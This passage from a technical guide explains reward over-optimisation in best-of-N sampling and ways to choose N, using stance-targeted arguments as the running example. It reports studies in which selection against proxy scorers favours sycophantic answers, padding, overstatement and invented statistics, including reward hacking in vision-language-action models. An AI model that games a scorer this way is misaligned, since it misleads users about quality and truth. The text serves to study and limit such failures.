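Larger proxies did better in the experiment. Both constants changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's size, and $b$ was lower in larger proxies. More training data also raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Using four times as much new data helped substantially, but repeating the same data four times didn't help.

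A larger base model didn't make over-optimisation worse. The 6-billion-parameter model started from a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter model and gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues interpret the two constants as reflecting two kinds of error. Independent noise makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score, which lowers $a$. The term with $b$ mostly reflects the proxy's errors on responses unlike those in its training data. For instance, if longer answers were better in that data, the proxy may keep giving longer answers higher scores well after the extra length has stopped improving them.

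Kwa and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion by examining the scores of two open reward models, which they found mostly consistent with light tails. Light-tailed errors that are independent of quality wouldn't cause a decline, so Kwa and colleagues attribute the one Gao and colleagues saw to a dependence between error and quality. That dependence would also explain why the fitted curve can fall below the base model. But Gao and colleagues used OpenAI's reward models, not the two examined here, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI's could have heavy-tailed errors.

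The gold reward model is also only a substitute for people. The experiment compares the proxy with the gold model, but does not test how well the gold model matches what a person wants.

### Where the decline has and hasn't appeared

Khalaf and colleagues repeated the experiment with small open models, scoring 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Their gold model was trained on human preferences, and their proxies had only 44 million parameters. In some runs, true quality rose and then fell as N grew. In others, the proxy's scores matched the gold model's so poorly that it was best not to select.

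Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a much larger gold model (70 billion parameters) and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of training comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000 and measured the highest average gain at any N up to 8,192. This peak grew in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, so each tenfold increase in data added slightly less than the one before. The pattern also held, with a slightly looser fit, when random noise reversed about a third of the preference labels.

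Their theory helps explain why extra draws stop being useful. If response quality is normally distributed, $M$ comparisons give the scorer only enough information for a gain of about $\sqrt{2\log M}$ standard deviations, however many responses are drawn. The gain is smaller if few of the comparisons are relevant to the prompt.

Over-optimisation also occurs without best-of-N sampling or a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar rise and fall in models trained directly on preferences. The curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning also matched these results.

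But responses don't always get worse at ordinary values of N. Gui, Shao and colleagues examined 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 responses per prompt, on tasks such as mathematics, code, general knowledge and instruction-following. Clear failures were rare, and all of them occurred in code generation. The study couldn't detect a decline that starts above N = 32.

A separate test used 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. When one reward model received both the question and the answer, accuracy showed no clear decline as N increased. When it received only the answer, accuracy peaked at N = 4 and had fallen by 6 percentage points at N = 256. Replacing the question with a neutral placeholder mostly prevented the drop, so an unfamiliar input format was probably part of the cause. A stance scorer could fail in the same way if it received text in an unusual format.

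### A test on sycophancy

The best-of-N test in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* compared the Claude 2 reward model with a version meant not to reward sycophancy. The second version was the same reward model with a short exchange added before each conversation, in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. Any difference between the two therefore came from the added text.

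They drew 32 responses per prompt from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful, and selected the best of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 32. They measured three forms of sycophancy: giving biased feedback on arguments that the user likes or dislikes, shifting answers towards the user's belief, and repeating the user's mistakes. The Claude 2 reward model was the worse of the two scorers, but selecting with it still reduced how often responses shifted towards the user's belief or repeated the user's mistakes.

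A harder test used 266 common misconceptions and up to 4,096 responses from a model that the researchers had told to be sycophantic. For the most difficult misconceptions, a perfect scorer would have returned a truthful response about 75% of the time, but the Claude 2 reward model did so only about 25% of the time.

The reward model had learned partly from human judgements, and people also preferred some convincing sycophantic responses to truthful ones. But scorers trained on preferences may not be the main source of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open model families on three benchmarks after each stage of training. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage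 points. This suggests that many sycophantic winners in best-of-N come from a pool of responses that was already sycophantic.

### What an over-optimised stance might look like

No published experiment appears to have measured how a large N affects the stance of the winning response. The following signs are inferences from how stance scorers work and from their documented errors. The examples are invented, and the target position is mild support for a higher fuel tax.

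| Sign | Example | Scorer likely to favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated claims | "Nobody can seriously oppose a higher fuel tax." | One that rates only which side a text takes |
| Repeated declarations | "I agree, but not strongly. My support is mild." | One that rates how clearly a text fits the label |
| Missing concessions | Rural drivers are never mentioned. | One that mistakes a concession for opposition |
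| Invented support | "Studies show that 83% of drivers would benefit." | One that rates quality or persuasiveness but can't check facts |
| Less variety | Every winner makes the same point about road repairs. | Any scorer with a consistent preference |

A scorer that measures strength can favor repetition over argument. The easiest text to label as "Agree" may be one that repeats its position several times, which would earn a nearly perfect score while giving the reader few reasons to support the tax. A user who checked only for overstatement, the more obvious risk with a side score, would miss this.

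Liu and colleagues noticed that models sometimes confused a cautious supporting argument that acknowledged objections with one that opposed the proposition. A scorer with this weakness would give higher scores to arguments that never mention an objection, even when the target position requires acknowledging one.

If the program also selects for quality or persuasiveness, it may choose responses with invented evidence. In the political persuasion experiments, choosing the most persuasive reply slightly lowered the accuracy of the open models' claims. A stance scorer does not directly reward false evidence, but a confidently stated statistic might make a position look clearer and so raise the score.

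Loss of variety is hard to see in a single response. Suppose 2% of the base model's arguments contain a certain phrase, and the scorer ranks those arguments above all others. At N = 64, the phrase will appear in 73% of the selected responses. Someone drafting one email might never notice, but a researcher simulating 100 survey respondents would get about 73 who use the same phrase.

If any of these signs becomes more common among winners as N rises, that is evidence of over-optimisation. Finding one in a single winner doesn't prove that selection caused it, since the base model may write that way anyway.

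### How a biased reader discards correct candidates

Selection can make responses worse even when the pool is already good. In the human labelling study described earlier, GPT-5.4 classified all 20 of its correct "Disagree" arguments as "Disagree strongly", so as a scorer it would have given all of them lower scores.

Suppose 95% of a model's arguments express "Disagree" and 5% are so weak that people would call them neutral. A reader that exaggerates strength might label the correct arguments "Disagree strongly" and the weak ones "Disagree". Best-of-N would then return a weak argument whenever the pool contained one.

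| N | Winner on target, according to people | Winner on target, according to the scorer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 5% |
| 4 | 81% | 19% |
| 16 | 44% | 56% |
| 64 | 4% | 96% |

These numbers are invented, and the human study covered only one proposition. But they show a case in which selection makes responses worse from the second draw onwards, even though the scores rise steadily. Averaging several answers from the same reader wouldn't help, because the error is consistent rather than random.

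Liu and colleagues found some evidence that the bias is more general. In all nine models they tested, moderate positions became extreme more often than extreme positions became moderate. They point out that this wouldn't happen if strength were just equally hard to judge in both directions. Their figures combine writing and reading, so they don't show how much of the bias comes from reading. If most of it does, a program that selects for moderate positions could discard good arguments and return weak ones, and its scores wouldn't show the problem.

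## Choosing N and limiting over-optimisation

The scores used to select responses can't show which N is best, because they keep rising as N grows, even after quality has started to fall. A second measure of quality is needed, from a held-out judge, which is a person or model that took no part in the selection.

### Plotting quality against N

The simplest safeguard is to plot the held-out ratings at several values of N and stop where they level off. One pool of candidates per prompt is enough:

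1. Draw 64 candidates for each prompt and score them all.
2. Find the highest-scoring candidate among the first one, the first 4, the first 16 and all 64.
3. Have the held-out judge rate these winners without showing it which N each came from.
4. Average the ratings at each N, and choose the smallest N that does about as well as the best.

The same candidate often wins at more than one N. For instance, the best of 16 is among the first 4 a quarter of the time. Each prompt therefore needs 3.25 ratings on average, or about 163 for 50 prompts.

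Fifty prompts give only a rough curve. If 70% of the selected responses are on target, the standard error is 6.5 percentage points. Using the same prompts at every N makes the comparison more precise, but a three-point rise between N = 16 and N = 64 could still easily be chance, and N = 64 requires four times as many samples.

A judge that can rate the whole pool gives a smoother curve. In a pool of $K$ candidates, the one with rank $r$ (1 is the worst) wins in a random subset of N with probability

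$$\binom{r-1}{N-1}\Big/\binom{K}{N}$$

Weighting the ratings by these probabilities gives the expected quality at any N up to $K$. The estimate gets noisier as N approaches $K$. At N = $K$ there is only one subset, so each prompt contributes a single winner. Drawing a pool several times larger than the largest N being considered reduces this noise.

### Estimating many values of N from one rating per prompt

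A deployed assistant may collect only one rating per prompt, because each user sees one response. In October 2026, Schweisthal and colleagues published BoN-DR, an estimator for this case. It needs one rated response per prompt, drawn from the base model, and $K$ further responses that need scores but no ratings.

Best-of-N makes a response with rank $F$ more common by a factor of $NF^{N-1}$. If the rated response outscores $L$ of the $K$ others, with no ties, BoN-DR estimates this factor as

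$$\hat{w}_N = N\binom{L}{N-1}\Big/\binom{K}{N-1}$$

Suppose the rated response outscores 60 of 63 others. Its weight is 3.4 at N = 4 and 7.0 at N = 16. At N = 64 it is zero, because three candidates beat it.

Multiplying each rating by its weight and averaging would already give an unbiased estimate, but at large N almost every weight is zero. In one test at N = 256, 3,973 rated prompts carried about as much information as 25. BoN-DR therefore adds a rough predictor of quality, $\hat{q}$, which can be a simple function of the score:

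$$\hat{V}_N = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\hat{m}_{N,i} + \hat{w}_{N,i}\,(y_i - \hat{q}_i)\Big]$$

Here $y_i$ is the rating for prompt $i$, $\hat{q}_i$ is the predicted rating of the same response, and $\hat{m}_{N,i}$ is the average predicted quality of the winner over all subsets of size N. The second term corrects the predictor's errors, so the estimate stays unbiased even if the predictor is poor.

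Choosing the N with the highest estimate is risky because the estimates are noisy. Schweisthal and colleagues propose a more cautious rule, Safe Improvement:

1. For each N above 1, estimate the gain over a single draw and its standard error.
2. Subtract a margin from each gain to get a lower confidence limit. The margin is wide enough that all the limits should hold at once with about 95% probability.
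3. Choose the N with the highest lower limit. If no limit is above zero, use N = 1.

They tested this on school mathematics with two reward models, Skywork and the weaker OASST, and values of N up to 256. The table shows the average gain in accuracy over a single draw, in percentage points.

| Reward model | Base model | Always N = 256 | Highest estimate | Safe Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
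| Skywork | Gemma-2-2B | 23.71 | 22.91 | 20.57 |
| Skywork | Llama-3.2-3B | 15.92 | 15.07 | 14.12 |
| Skywork | Qwen3.5-4B | 3.11 | 2.91 | 2.23 |
| OASST | Gemma-2-2B | 4.23 | 4.51 | 3.98 |
| OASST | Llama-3.2-3B | −0.51 | −0.09 | −0.05 |
| OASST | Qwen3.5-4B | −1.50 | −0.82 | −0.19 |

With the better reward model, cautious choices of N scored one to three points lower than always drawing 256 responses. With OASST and Qwen, not selecting at all worked best. Choosing the N with the highest estimate led to a harmful N in 73% of repeated runs, and Safe Improvement reduced this to 14%.

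That is still well above the intended 5%, because the confidence intervals were too narrow at large N. Adding N = 512 to the options raised the 14% to 33%. It is therefore safer to leave out values of N that can't be measured well from the data.

BoN-DR suits a service with thousands of rated responses. For a project with 50 propositions, rating the winners directly is simpler and probably more accurate. BoN-DR also assumes that different responses get different scores, so a judge that rates from 0 to 10 would need a way to break ties.

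### Trusting the top score less

Instead of lowering N, a program can keep a large pool and select from it less aggressively. Soft best-of-N draws and scores N candidates as usual, then picks candidate $i$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{\lambda s_i}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda s_j}}$$

The method has one extra setting, $\lambda$. When $\lambda$ is 0 the choice is random, and as $\lambda$ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-N. The four fuel-tax arguments in the first section scored 4, 3, 9 and 0. At $\lambda = 1$, the program returns the on-target argument 99% of the time. At $\lambda = 0.2$, this falls to 55%, and the program returns the attack on the tax 9% of the time. Softening the stance score is therefore a poor idea when that score is reliable. It makes more sense to filter out off-target candidates first and then soften only the quality ranking.

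Khalaf and colleagues tested soft best-of-N on 60,000 responses to one prompt, using a proxy score they made misleading for only the top 5%. When N was about 50 or more, a well-chosen $\lambda$ gave roughly 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N. In a more realistic test with trained reward models, some proxies were so poor that the best $\lambda$ was zero.

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a weaker benefit from soft selection in models that turn images and instructions into physical actions, and describes it as a modest mitigation. At N = 75, no single setting was best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding violations under every type of scoring error.

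Khalaf and colleagues also propose Best-of-Poisson, which has one setting, $\mu$, in place of N:

1. Draw a random whole number from a Poisson distribution with mean $\mu$, and add one.
2. Run ordinary best-of-N with that many candidates.

With $\mu = 15$, the average number of candidates is 16. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) finds that the approach improves little on ordinary best-of-N, probably because ordinary best-of-N is already close to the best possible trade-off between score and KL divergence.

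Best-of-Poisson still needs a good value of $\mu$, just as soft best-of-N needs a good $\lambda$. HedgeTune, from the same paper, finds these settings or N itself. It takes a sample of responses with both proxy scores and true ratings, converts the scores to ranks and looks for the point where true quality stops rising. For ordinary best-of-N, if $Q(u)$ is the average quality at rank $u$, that point satisfies

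$$\int_0^1 Q(u)\,(1 + N\ln u)\,u^{N-1}\,du = 0$$

The left side of the equation is the slope of the winner's expected quality as N changes. HedgeTune relies on the curve of expected quality against N having at most one turning point. If quality instead peaks, dips and rises again, as in the previous section's example, the equation holds at the bottom of the dip as well as at the peak. A user can tell the two apart by plotting the whole curve from the same ratings.

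### Penalising unusual candidates

Regularised best-of-N lowers the score of candidates that differ from the rest of the pool, on the theory that a strange response with a high score is more likely to be a scoring error. *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (2024) does this in three steps:

1. Convert each candidate into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
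2. Calculate the distance $d_{ij}$ between every two candidates, as one minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings.
3. Return the candidate with the highest value of

$$s_i - \frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} d_{ij}$$

Setting $\beta = 0$ gives ordinary best-of-N, while a very large $\beta$ makes the method ignore the score and return the most typical candidate. The same paper found that a more obvious penalty, based on each response's probability under the base model, mostly failed to improve on best-of-N.

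Ichihara and colleagues compared several penalties on three sets of prompts, with 128 responses per prompt and five reward models as scorers. They used a sixth reward model as a proxy for true quality. They tuned $\beta$ on separate prompts, then measured how often each method beat ordinary best-of-N, with 50% meaning no difference.

The similarity penalty won between 49.0% and 62.2% of comparisons across the 15 combinations, and more than 53% in only two. In those two, the scorer's ranking had correlations of only 0.09 and 0.14 with the sixth model's. Where the correlation was 0.09, a random response beat the scorer's pick from 128 slightly more often than not. With the most accurate scorer, the penalty won 49.9% of comparisons on all three sets. The penalty therefore mainly protects against a bad scorer, and finding a better scorer would help more.

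A simpler penalty of $\beta$ divided by the response's length did about as well, with win rates of 49.9% to 54.8%. This penalty favours longer responses, and the test can't show whether those responses were better or the sixth reward model merely scored them higher because of their length.

Ichihara and colleagues also studied versions of best-of-N that choose a response at random from an adjusted distribution. They prove that these versions maximise the worst-case reward when the scorer's errors stay within certain limits. In practice, the version based on similarity won about half its comparisons, and the one based on probability won between 1.4% and 42.3%. The researchers suggest that the scorer's real errors may have exceeded those limits.

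A more basic problem with the similarity penalty is that it can favour stance drift, because the typical response may be the one that drifts. Suppose a pool has 12 overstated arguments and 4 mild ones. If the distance is 0.1 between arguments of the same kind and 0.3 otherwise, the average distance is 0.14 for an overstated argument and 0.24 for a mild one, so the penalty favours overstatement. Removing off-target candidates before calculating the distances avoids this.

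### Methods for short answers and for gradual rewriting

*Majority of the Bests* (2025) improves on best-of-N when many responses can share the same final answer, as in mathematics. Suppose best-of-N returns the right answer 40% of the time and each of three wrong answers 20% of the time. The right answer is the most likely result, so a method that always returned the most likely result would be right every time. The paper estimates that result by bootstrapping, which means resampling from the existing pool:

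1. Draw a random group of candidates from the pool, with replacement.
2. Record the final answer of the group's highest-scoring candidate.
3. Repeat many times and return the answer that wins most often.

The groups have to be smaller than the pool. If groups of 64 are drawn with replacement from a pool of 64, the top candidate appears in 63% of them, so its answer always wins, as it would without groups. With groups of eight, it appears in only 12%.

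This is of little use for holding a position, for the same reasons as majority voting.

QAlign, which Gonçalo Faria and Noah Smith introduced in 2025, revises one response repeatedly instead of choosing from a fixed pool:

1. Sample a response $y$ from the base model.
2. Pick a random position in it, keep everything before that position and let the model write a new ending. Call the result $y'$.
3. Replace $y$ with $y'$ with probability

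$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{|y|}{|y'|}\,e^{(s(y')-s(y))/\beta}\right)$$

4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

Here $|y|$ is the length of the response in tokens. After enough steps, the responses follow the optimal distribution described earlier, with $\lambda = 1/\beta$. More computation therefore brings the method closer to a fixed distribution, whereas increasing N makes best-of-N favour high-scoring responses more and more strongly. Faria and Smith report that the method outperforms best-of-N on school mathematics.

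QAlign could suit arguments that go wrong only at the end, since it can keep a good opening and replace an overstated conclusion. But its steps must run one after another, and the model must be able to continue a partial response, which some commercial services don't allow. QAlign also relies on the scorer, so a small $\beta$ can still lead to over-optimisation if the scorer is bad.

### The dispute over whether best-of-N is optimal

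Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that best-of-N can fall short of the best possible method even with an ideal N. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prove that best-of-N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor when N is well chosen. The results are compatible because they use different measures of success and scoring error.

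| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Average true quality | Win rate against the base model |
| Scoring error | Average squared difference between score and true quality | Share of response pairs that the scorer puts in the wrong order |
| Best-of-N with an ideal N | Suboptimal in general | Optimal up to a logarithmic factor |
| Best-of-N with a very large N | Can over-optimise | Can over-optimise |

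Let $\epsilon^2$ be the average squared error in the scores. Even if this average is small, a proportion $1/N$ of responses could each be overrated by $\sqrt{N}\epsilon$. On a scale from 0 to 1 with $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $N = 100$, 1% of responses could be overrated by 0.1, and 100 draws would include at least one of them 63% of the time. The possible loss from scoring errors therefore grows as $\sqrt{N}\epsilon$, while the loss from missing good responses shrinks roughly as $1/N$.

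Ignoring constants, the two losses are equal at $N = \epsilon^{-2/3}$, where each is $\epsilon^{2/3}$. For $\epsilon = 0.01$, N is about 22 and the loss is about 0.05, while the best possible method would lose about 0.01.

Sriraman and Block argue that average quality is often the wrong target, because people usually compare responses rather than give them meaningful scores. Win rate also penalises very bad responses less, since a disastrous response counts as one loss, the same as a slightly worse one. Huang and colleagues' result depends on rare responses with large differences in quality, which can change an average a lot but barely affect a win rate.

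Neither theorem gives a usable value of N. Sriraman and Block's limit on the loss from scoring errors is proportional to $N\epsilon\ln(1/\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is now the share of pairs in the wrong order. If the constant is 1 and the scorer gets 20% of pairs wrong, the limit is above 1 at N = 4. A win rate can't fall by more than 1, so that limit rules nothing out.

The choice between win rate and average quality matters less for stance than for ranking the arguments that pass a stance filter. An argument is either on target or not, and in both papers best-of-N is close to optimal for yes-or-no quality if N is well chosen. For ranking, win rate is a sensible measure if the main risk is a slightly dull email, but average quality is better if one invented statistic could do serious harm.

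Both papers propose rules that keep quality from collapsing as N grows. Huang and colleagues' version, InferenceTimePessimism, works like this:

1. Draw and score N candidates.
2. Find the cut-off $c$ at which the average of $\max(0, (s_i - c)/\beta)$ over the pool is 1. These values are the candidates' weights.
3. Go through candidates in random order, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight, and return the first one accepted.

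The smaller $\beta$ is, the more the weight concentrates on the top few candidates. Sriraman and Block's simpler rule draws N candidates and returns one at random from the top $N/M$ (rounded up), where $M$ sets how selective the method is. The next table shows how often each rule would return each of four candidates.

| Score | Ordinary best-of-N | Soft, λ = 5 | Pessimistic, β = 0.1 | Random from the top half |
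|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100% | 60% | 62.5% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0% | 36% | 37.5% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| 0 | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

Huang and colleagues tested their rule with Phi-3-Mini, a small open model, on three benchmarks with four reward models. At N = 8,192, the rule had higher average accuracy than best-of-N in 8 of the 12 combinations, although many differences were within the margin of error. The largest relative benefit came with the weakest reward model on school mathematics, where the rule raised accuracy by 0.9% over the base model, while best-of-N lowered it by 5.6%.

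That comparison used the best $\beta$ for their method but a fixed, very large N for best-of-N. Sriraman and Block point out that best-of-N with a well-chosen N mostly did better in those experiments, either in quality or in the number of samples needed. They don't test their own rule on a language model, and they expect ordinary best-of-N to remain the usual choice.

Still, choosing from the top few is easy to add and limits the damage from rare scoring errors. In the earlier example of a scorer that favours invented statistics, the best of 64 responses contains an invented statistic 47% of the time. A random choice from the top four contains one 16% of the time, and this rate stays at 16% for larger N if $M$ remains 16.

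### A worked example with 50 propositions

Suppose someone needs one argument for each of 50 propositions, and every argument must express "Agree" and not "Agree strongly". All the results below are illustrative. The procedure has seven steps:

1. **Write the target.** For each proposition, add a line that distinguishes "Agree" from "Agree strongly".
2. **Measure the baseline.** Draw 64 arguments per proposition. Have people label the stance of four from each, 200 in all, without showing them the target. At the pace of Liu and colleagues' annotators, this takes each person about eight hours.
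3. **Filter by stance.** A model labels the stance of every argument, also without seeing the target. Discard everything it doesn't label "Agree", and use the 200 human labels to estimate its error rates.
4. **Rank by quality.** A separate scorer ranks the arguments that pass. If none pass, the program reports a failure instead of returning the least bad one.
5. **Compare values of N.** Find the winners for N = 1, 4, 16 and 64 within the same pool.
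6. **Check the winners.** A model from a different developer labels them all, and people label a random sample. They should also read some rejected arguments, in case the filter is discarding good ones.
7. **Confirm the choice.** Draw a fresh pool at the chosen N and check it again, because the N that did best on the first pool may have been lucky.

Suppose 50% of draws are on target for 10 of the propositions, 10% for another 20, 2% for 19 more and none for the last one, an average of 14.8% across all 50. Suppose also that the filter accepts 90% of on-target arguments and 5% of the others, and that the quality ranking is unrelated to stance. The table shows the expected number of propositions in each category.

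| N | Pool contains an on-target argument | Returned, on target | Returned, off target | Nothing returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 41 |
| 4 | 18 | 16 | 7 | 27 |
| 16 | 32 | 25 | 16 | 9 |
| 64 | 44 | 28 | 22 | 0 |

Raising N from 16 to 64 puts an on-target argument in the pool for 12 more propositions, but the program returns one for only 3 more. On difficult propositions, most of the arguments that pass the filter are off-target ones accepted by mistake, so with a larger pool the program sometimes returns an off-target argument where it would otherwise have reported failure. If an off-target argument does as much harm as an on-target one does good, N = 4 and N = 16 are about equally useful and N = 64 is worse.

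A stricter filter would help, and so would a better prompt. Suppose reflection with extra reasoning, the most effective remedy in Liu and colleagues' tests, raises the rates here to 90%, 75% and 60% but leaves the last proposition at zero. If a reflected argument uses 1,040 output tokens and a plain one 130, two reflected arguments cost the same to write as 16 plain ones. The same filter and quality ranking then give:

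| Candidates per proposition | Output tokens | On target | Off target | Nothing returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 plain | 2,080 | 25 | 16 | 9 |
| 2 reflected | 2,080 | 42 | 1 | 7 |
| 64 plain | 8,320 | 28 | 22 | 0 |
| 8 reflected | 8,320 | 48 | 1 | 1 |

Reflection is much better under these assumptions, but the real gain may be smaller. Running both methods on the same propositions would measure it, provided the comparison counts every token, including hidden reasoning, failed drafts and scoring.

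The last proposition needs separate treatment. It could be "The use of AI should be abandoned", for which GPT-5.4's "Agree" arguments argued against it. A larger N hides the problem because, with the plain prompt, the filter wrongly accepts at least one argument 96% of the time at N = 64, compared with 19% at N = 4.

You can't tell from the number of accepted arguments either. Out of 64 candidates, the filter accepts about three for this proposition and about four for a proposition where 2% of draws are on target, so someone has to read them. If none of the 64 is on target, the true rate could still be as high as 4.6%, at 95% confidence. If the rate were 1%, you would need 299 draws for a 95% chance of finding at least one on-target argument.

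The remedy is to change what the model writes. The user could ask for disagreement with "People should continue to use AI", supply an outline that includes one conceded objection, or try a different model. To check whether the change worked, the user can draw twenty new responses and have people label them. If some are on target, the user can apply the filter again and choose a new N. If none are, a person may have to write that argument.
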